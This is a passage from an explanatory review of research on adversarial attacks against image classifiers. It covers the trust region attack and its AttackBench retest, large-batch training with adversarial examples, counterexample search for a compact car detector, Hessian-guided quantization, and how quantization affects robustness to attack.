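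The trust region attack's clearest advantage over CW is speed. On ResNet-50, it took 1.02 seconds per image, compared with 27.04 for CW. It was 37.5 times faster than CW on VGG-16, 15 times faster on AlexNet, and up to 14.5 times faster on CIFAR-10. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool was even faster.

CW and the trust region attack are closer in the size of the change they need than their ImageNet averages suggest. CW has the better worst case on three of the four ImageNet networks, including ResNet-50, where it needed a change of 1.1% against 1.5% for the fixed-radius attack. CW's averages look suspicious because they are larger than DeepFool's on all four networks. CW searches at length for the smallest change and should not lose to a greedy method like DeepFool, so its runs probably stopped early or used unsuitable settings. On CIFAR-10, CW beat DeepFool and matched or slightly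 beat the trust region attack on average, with 0.62% against 0.66% on a ResNet.

The adaptive version, which needs no tuning, has about the same averages as the hand-tuned, fixed-radius version, but its worst cases on ImageNet are clearly worse. On VGG-16, its worst case is 3.8%, compared with 1.2% for the hand-tuned version. The abstract's claim of "at most 1.5%" for ResNet-50 therefore describes the hand-tuned attack.

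Yao and colleagues also claim changes up to 3.9 times smaller than DeepFool's for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, when the attack had to reach the class with the most distant boundary. But their worst-case L2 results for that test are 8.74% for DeepFool and 6.23% for the trust region attack, a factor of 1.4. The closest match in the paper is the VGG-16 worst case above, 4.4% against 1.2%, a factor of about 3.7 that could be 3.9 before rounding. However, a worst case depends on a single image out of thousands. In average L2 change, the fixed-radius attack improved on DeepFool by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3 for the nearest class and 1.7 to 1.9 for the most distant one.

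None of the networks had any defence against attack, a notable omission because Yao and colleagues say they wanted faster attacks mainly to evaluate defences.

### An independent retest

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, including the trust region attack. It limited each attack to 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward passes (computing the output) and backward passes (computing a gradient). Once an attack reached this limit, the benchmark gave it correct predictions and zero gradients, so it could make no more progress. The benchmark also kept the best adversarial example from each run, whereas many implementations return only the last one.

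The score, called optimality, compares an attack with the best result that any of the tested attacks achieved on each image. As the permitted change ε grows, a network's accuracy under attack falls from its clean accuracy ρ toward zero. Let ε₀ be the size at which the combined best attack reaches zero, A the area under the curve for the attack in question up to ε₀, and A* the area for the combined best attack. Then

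optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

If the smallest known adversarial changes for two correctly classified images are 1 and 2, then ρ = 1, ε₀ = 2 and A* = 1.5. An attack that needs changes of 1.2 and 2 has A = 1.6, so its optimality is (2 − 1.6)/(2 − 1.5), or 80%.

The table gives L2 results for two of the CIFAR-10 networks. C1 has no defence, and C5 had strong adversarial training with extra data. DDN is another fast L2 attack, from 2018, and APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size. The trust region attack appears in two unlabelled configurations, and the C1 figures are for the quicker one.

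| Attack | Optimality on C1 | Backward passes on C1 | Images fooled on C5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepFool (Foolbox library) | 67.2% | 80 | 100% |
| Trust region | 87.6% | 27 | about 38% |
| CW (Foolbox library) | 95.8% | 780 | 100% |
| DDN (Foolbox library) | 98.0% | 1,000 | 100% |
| APGD, several target classes | 98.9% | 536 | 100% |

The C1 results support the 2019 paper. The trust region attack came far closer than DeepFool to the best known perturbations and used fewer backward passes. It came within about eight points of CW with one twenty-ninth as many backward passes, and ran roughly 15 to 19 times faster than CW.

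Against C5, the trust region attack failed on most images, and the 38% overstates its success because the benchmark's success rates seem to include images that the network gets wrong without any attack. (A faulty implementation of APGD that made one forward pass and no backward passes still has a success rate of 7.6% on C5.) Of the images that C5 had classified correctly, the trust region attack made it misclassify about a third. The attack also had limited success under L2 against two other defended networks. It fooled one with a certified defence, which comes with a mathematical guarantee for small changes, on 78% of images, and one that obscures its gradients on 55–59%.

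The optimality scores for these failures are best ignored. The APGD version that never attacked anything has a listed score of 70.9% on C5, but the formula would give zero, so the published scores were evidently calculated differently for failed images.

The weakness is specific to L2. Under L-infinity, the attack fooled C5 on every image, with an optimality of 91–92% and as few as 23 backward passes, and it fooled each of the other networks on about 97% or more of images. This makes a basic flaw in the algorithm unlikely. Cinà and colleagues ran almost everything with default settings, and the most likely explanation is that the default L2 steps were too short for a network that requires larger changes. On C5, the L2 attack averaged between 1,400 and 1,750 passes per image, which suggests that many runs hit the limit.

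The example commands in *TRAttack*, the code published by Yao, Gholami and colleagues, allow up to 2,000 iterations on CIFAR-10 and 5,000 on ImageNet. Each iteration needs at least one forward and one backward pass, so running all 2,000 CIFAR-10 iterations would take at least twice AttackBench's budget. On a CIFAR-10 image, a step of radius 0.001 is about 55 times as long in Euclidean distance under the L-infinity norm as under the L2 norm, and a thousand of the L2 steps cover a distance of at most 1.

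The attack might therefore do much better with other settings. But one of its main claimed advantages was that it needed no tuning, and someone who evaluated C5 under L2 with its default settings would have concluded that the network was far more robust than it is.

An attack's results depend on its implementation as well as its algorithm. On C1, five versions of CW scored from 65.3% to 96.0%, so whether an attack is "comparable to CW" depends heavily on which version is used. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn against using library versions of attacks without checking them, and cite a case where APGD's optimality was 90.9% in one library and 26% in another.

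### Later attacks and current practice

The best attacks in AttackBench share some features with the trust region method. Nearly all of them normalize the gradient, so its length does not determine the step size, and none of the top-ranked ones keeps the step size fixed. But the trust region attack cannot improve on the first adversarial example it finds, because it stops as soon as the label changes.

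DDN looks for a misclassification within a given norm, then reduces the norm and tries again. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) reports that on MNIST, DDN's average change to the images came within 5% of CW's in 100 iterations, while CW took 54,007. DDN works only for L2, but *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) introduced a successor, FMN, that also covers other norms. FMN also draws on FAB, an attack that stays close to the decision boundary while it shrinks the change.

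Across AttackBench's CIFAR-10 networks, DDN and APGD tied for first under the L2 norm, and APGD with several target classes led under L-infinity. Jérôme Rony co-wrote both DDN and AttackBench, but APGD comes from a different group. The trust region attack was not in the top five for either norm. It remains available in *Adversarial Library*, one of the code libraries that AttackBench tested, which has an entry in the OECD's catalogue.

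AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of attacks from 2020 that needs no tuning, is the usual choice for evaluating defences in 2025 and 2026. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) lists its four parts: two versions of APGD with different losses, FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. That paper also runs CW separately. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) calls AutoAttack a standard, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes it as an ensemble designed for reliable evaluation. RobustBench, a widely used public leaderboard, also bases its rankings on AutoAttack.

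Cinà and colleagues concluded from AttackBench that researchers should test new defences with different attacks from the usual ones. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues object that AutoAttack measures accuracy at a single value of ε. Attacks that look for the smallest change, as the trust region attack does, give the whole curve of accuracy against ε. Scionis and colleagues combined several such attacks and tested them on 13 defences. Under L2, with 4,000 passes per image, their ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes. On CIFAR-10 under L2, moving ε away from RobustBench's usual value also shifted 17 defences by at least five places in the rankings.

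## What the work shows about efficient models: faster training, small networks and quantization

Keutzer and his co-authors worked on networks that train quickly, networks designed to be small, and networks compressed after training, but they did not test all three equally for robustness. In the 2018 study, they attacked networks trained with large batches. They tested a small object detector on difficult road scenes, which is different from attacking individual pixels. They measured the compressed networks' accuracy only on ordinary images.

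### Quick to train

The earlier 2018 study found that large batches led to sharp minima and adversarial training led to flatter ones, which suggested that adversarial training could make large batches work better. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Large Batch Size Training of Neural Networks with Adversarial Training*, using a method called ABSA ("adaptive batch size adversarial").

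An earlier method starts with small batches and enlarges them at the points where training would normally cut the learning rate. Its first 30 of 90 passes through the data use small batches, which only a few processors can share. Even if the other 60 passes took no time at all, training would be only three times as fast. ABSA uses curvature to enlarge the batch sooner:

1. After each pass through the data, estimate the top eigenvalue of the weight Hessian by power iteration, which takes about ten Hessian-vector products.
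2. If the eigenvalue has fallen below half its last recorded value, or if ten passes have gone by without a change of batch size, double both the batch size and the learning rate.
3. Mix FGSM images into each batch. Their share starts at 20%, halves whenever the batch doubles, and drops to zero for the last part of training.

The idea is to keep the noise of small batches while the loss surface is sharp and switch to large batches once it flattens.

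The training uses few adversarial images. In a run that starts with batches of 128, they make up 20% of the batch at first, or about 26 images. After seven doublings, the batch size is 16,384 and their share is 0.16%, which is still about 26 images. The FGSM step is also small, with an ε of 0.005, compared with 0.02 in the 2018 tests on CIFAR-10.

These are the results for the compact network SqueezeNext on CIFAR-10:

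| Training method | Largest batch | Updates | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 128 | 78,125 | 92.02% |
| Plain | 16,384 | 610 | 47.84% |
| Earlier growing-batch method | 16,384 | 28,828 | 90.19% |
| ABSA without adversarial examples | 16,384 | 17,485 | 92.12% |
| ABSA | 16,384 | 24,361 | 91.97% |

Plain training used the large batch from the start and so made only 610 updates, a fortieth of ABSA's total, which makes the gap between 47.84% and 91.97% less impressive than it looks. A fairer comparison is with plain training at a batch size of 128, whose accuracy ABSA matched with less than a third of the updates.

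On this network, adversarial examples made no difference to average accuracy, which was 91.83% with and without them across the seven maximum batch sizes that Yao and colleagues tried. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 reached 70.24% with adversarial examples and 70.15% without, and both runs took 66,393 updates. Plain training reached 70.46% in 450,000 updates.

ABSA cut the training time for that ResNet-18 from almost 35 hours to about eight, a 4.24-fold speedup. Tuning the warm-up phase raised the speedup to 8.78-fold. ABSA saves time by using larger batches that can be spread across more GPUs, not by reducing the number of images processed. Each GPU handled 256 images at a time, so a batch of 16,384 can occupy 64 GPUs, while the baseline's batch of 256 fills only one. Computing the Hessian information took 9.3% of ABSA's total time.

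Adversarial training helped more in some of the other experiments. It added about one point on average for a ResNet-20 and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, and 3.7 points for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 at the largest batch size. Yao and colleagues trained the two CIFAR-10 networks without data augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes to the training images) but used it for SqueezeNext. The FGSM images may therefore have partly substituted for augmentation, although the CIFAR-100 network was trained with augmentation and still gained.

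All of these figures are for clean images. Yao and colleagues list weak robustness among the drawbacks of large batches, but they report no accuracy under attack in either the main text or the appendix. Kamath and colleagues found that robustness hardly changed with batch size when they raised the learning rate along with it. ABSA also raises the two together, so there is reason to expect that networks trained with it are about as robust as those trained with small batches, but this would have to be tested by attacking them.

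In a small trial in the appendix to the trust region paper, Yao and colleagues replaced FGSM with their own attack in ABSA. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where baseline accuracy was 83.50% at a batch size of 128. With batches of up to 16,000, accuracy was 84.32% using FGSM and 87.79% using the L-infinity trust region attack. They considered CW infeasible for this purpose because it was about 15 times slower.

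These figures are apparently for clean images too, so they suggest that a stronger attack can be a better regularizer, but not that it makes a better defence. The baseline is also low for CIFAR-10, probably because this setup had no data augmentation, and the gain might shrink if augmentation were added. Yao and colleagues use the trial only to illustrate why fast attacks matter, and leave thorough testing to future work.

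### Small by design

Keutzer co-wrote the paper that introduced SqueezeDet, a compact network that detects cars and other objects in road images. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) searched for scenes where it fails and then retrained it on them. Keutzer is the fourth of that 2018 paper's six authors.

Their image generator places one to three cars on a road background. Fourteen numbers control the scene, including the background, the position of each car, and the brightness and contrast. Because the program places the cars, every image comes with the correct answer. The researchers scored the detector on precision, the share of its detections that are real cars, and recall, the share of real cars it detects. They counted an image as a counterexample if either score fell below 75%.

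These counterexamples are scenes that the detector gets wrong. Unlike the adversarial examples in the 2018 and 2019 attack papers, they have no original image and no limit on the size of a change. Dreossi and colleagues argue that changes meaningful on the road, such as moving a car, are more useful for training than changes to individual pixels.

After training on 1,500 generated images, SqueezeDet had 98.47% precision and 98.43% recall on ordinary test images from the same generator. The researchers then added 750 images of various kinds to the training set and tested each retrained network on a mixed set of new counterexamples:

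| Images added | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.09% | 76.32% |
| Cropped, flipped or blurred training images | 69.94% | 81.38% |
| Counterexamples found by random search | 77.04% | 88.18% |
| Counterexamples spread evenly over the space of scenes | 79.80% | 88.28% |

The scores in the first row are low because the test set contains only images that the original network got wrong. It is more useful to compare the kinds of added image. Counterexamples clearly beat conventional augmentation, though they have an advantage because they come from the same search as the test images.

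After two rounds of retraining, a new search still found scenes on which the best network had only 53.08% precision and 70.17% recall. But such scenes became harder to find. The first search took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and the researchers abandoned a fourth after more than 50. They treat this growing difficulty as an informal measure of assurance. Accuracy on ordinary test images rose slightly during retraining.

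All the images were synthetic, so the results may not hold on real roads. Dreossi and colleagues also did not run the same search on a larger detector, so it is unclear whether SqueezeDet's small size contributed to its failures.

Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), working without Keutzer, later showed how such a failure can affect a whole driving system. They used their toolkit, *VERIFAI*, to test a simulated car that relied on a network based on SqueezeDet to steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. Their search found that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, and the car then changed lanes too late and crashed.

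### Compressed after training

Training a network usually uses 32 bits per number. Quantization stores the network's weights, and sometimes its activations (the values one layer passes to the next), with fewer bits. With three bits, a weight can take only eight values, so rounding changes most weights noticeably.

Some layers tolerate this much better than others, so it makes sense to give different layers different numbers of bits. But with four options for each of 50 layers there are about 10³⁰ combinations, far too many to try. Dong, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *HAWQ*, used the Hessian to narrow the choice. Near a minimum, rounding a block of weights by ΔW raises the loss by about

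½ ΔWᵀ H ΔW

so a block with high curvature needs more precision. HAWQ, a method that Keutzer co-authored, computes the top eigenvalue λ of each block's own Hessian, divides it by the number of weights n in the block, and gives more bits to blocks with a higher λ/n. The division is a compromise, because extra bits for a large block take up more memory. For example, a block with λ = 10 and 100,000 weights gets priority over one with λ = 20 and a million weights.

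On ImageNet, HAWQ shrank SqueezeNext from 10.1 to 1.09 megabytes, while accuracy fell from 69.38% to 68.02%. Quantizing the network to a similar size without the Hessian gave 65.39% accuracy. Dong and colleagues tested the ranking more directly by reversing it for another network, Inception-V3. Accuracy after retraining was 66.72%, compared with about 74.3% with the original ranking, even though the reversed version was less compressed.

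The top eigenvalue measures curvature in only one direction. Dong, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *HAWQ-V2*, illustrate this with the functions 100x² + y² and 100x² + 99y². Both have a top eigenvalue of 200, but the second rises much faster along y. The average eigenvalue reflects this difference: it is 101 for the first function and 199 for the second.

They justify using this average by assuming that rounding moves the weights equally far, by an amount a, along each of the n eigenvectors. Then ‖ΔW‖² = na², and the rise in the loss is

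½ a² Σλᵢ = ½ ‖ΔW‖² · (Σλᵢ / n)

The same total rounding error therefore does more damage in a layer with a higher average eigenvalue. Real rounding errors may not spread so evenly, but the rule worked well in practice. HAWQ-V2 also chooses the number of bits automatically, whereas HAWQ gave only a ranking. At about one megabyte, SqueezeNext's accuracy rose to 68.38%.

The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues equals its trace, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. Researchers can estimate the trace from Hessian-vector products. They fill a vector z with random +1s and −1s, compute zᵀHz, and average the results over several such vectors. If H is a 2×2 matrix with 3 and 2 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere, zᵀHz is 7 when the two signs agree and 3 when they differ, and the average is 5, which is the trace. Estimating the trace for all 54 layers of a ResNet-50 took 30 minutes on four GPUs.

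PyHessian, the group's software package, computes the Hessian's largest eigenvalues, its trace and its full eigenvalue distribution. Yao and colleagues used it to test the belief that batch normalization makes the loss surface smoother. Removing batch normalization made the surface sharper in ResNets with 32 or 38 layers but flatter in a 20-layer ResNet. The effect of a design choice on curvature can thus reverse with depth, which is another reason not to treat curvature as a general score for networks.

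None of this measures resistance to attack. Song, Fallon and Li (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, give a simple formula that shows the difference. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, then changing both the weights and the input shifts the output by

WΔx + ΔWx + ΔWΔx

Quantization introduces the term ΔWx, and HAWQ is designed to limit its effect on the loss. The term WΔx comes from the attack and is present even at full precision. Average curvature is a reasonable guide to the effect of rounding errors because they are not chosen to do harm, whereas an attacker looks for the direction that increases the loss most.

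### Attacks on quantized networks

Other groups did attack quantized networks. Their tests, described below, date from 2019 to 2021 and mostly use small image classifiers, so they are weak evidence about the much larger vision and language models that companies compress today.

Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, quantized the activations of a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, then attacked it with FGSM, changing each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255:

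| Bits per activation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 19.0% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 8.5% |

At five bits, clean accuracy is almost unchanged, but accuracy under attack drops by nine points. For VGG-16 at five bits, it drops by 25.3 points. As in the 2018 study, measuring only clean accuracy would have missed the problem.

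Rounding can erase a small difference between values or enlarge it. If values round to whole numbers, 0.2 and 0.3 both become 0, but 0.4 and 0.6 become 0 and 1, so a difference of 0.2 grows to 1. Lin and colleagues found that three-bit rounding after the first layer reduced the effect of weak attacks and magnified that of stronger ones. The disturbance also grows from layer to layer, so even a small change to the image can become large enough for rounding to magnify it.

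Lin and colleagues' remedy is a training penalty that discourages each layer from amplifying differences in its input. With the strongest penalty, the five-bit network had 95.8% accuracy on clean inputs and 51.8% under attack, better than the ordinary network at full precision. However, when Song and colleagues tried to reproduce the method, they got worse results than Lin and colleagues had reported. They also found that the penalty took too much computation in deeper and wider networks.

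Quantizing the weights can produce the opposite pattern. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021) trained networks with a single hidden layer of 100 units on MNIST, using between one and ten bits per weight. Against FGSM with an ε below about 0.01, more bits gave higher accuracy. Above that, fewer bits did, and one-bit weights did best. They attribute this to precise weights letting a network draw its boundaries closer to the training examples, which helps on clean images but means a smaller perturbation can push an image across a boundary.

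Gorsline and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that the attack itself was failing. A rounding function is flat between its jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Attacks and training methods usually get around this by computing gradients as if rounding left each value unchanged, but the resulting gradient can point in a poor direction. In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) therefore included two attacks that need no gradients. They concluded that quantization offers little real protection and that quantizing activations can severely mask the gradients. They also found that adversarial examples made for a full-precision network often fail on its quantized version, and the same holds between versions with different numbers of bits. Testing a quantized network with images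 made for the original would therefore make it look safer than it is.

Quantization can also sharply reduce the accuracy of a network that has had adversarial training. Song and colleagues reduced the weights of several networks to three bits. On MNIST, the clean accuracy of an ordinary network fell only from 99.17% to 98.97%, while that of an adversarially trained network fell from 98.40% to 42.69%. The adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD fell from 97.77% to 33.78%. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network fell from 87.27% to 19.84% in clean accuracy and from 66.8% to 17.9% under PGD.

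After quantization, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network did nearly as badly on clean images as on attacked ones, so it had lost its ability to classify at all, not just its robustness. The crude quantization method was partly responsible, since it cut even the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 95.00% to 47.92%. HAWQ compressed a smaller CIFAR-10 network, with some weights at two bits, and lost only 0.15 points, but it retrained the network to recover from the rounding. Retraining may not be enough for an adversarially trained network. When Song and colleagues combined adversarial training with training that anticipates quantization, they got even worse results than with adversarial training alone, although they do not give the figures.
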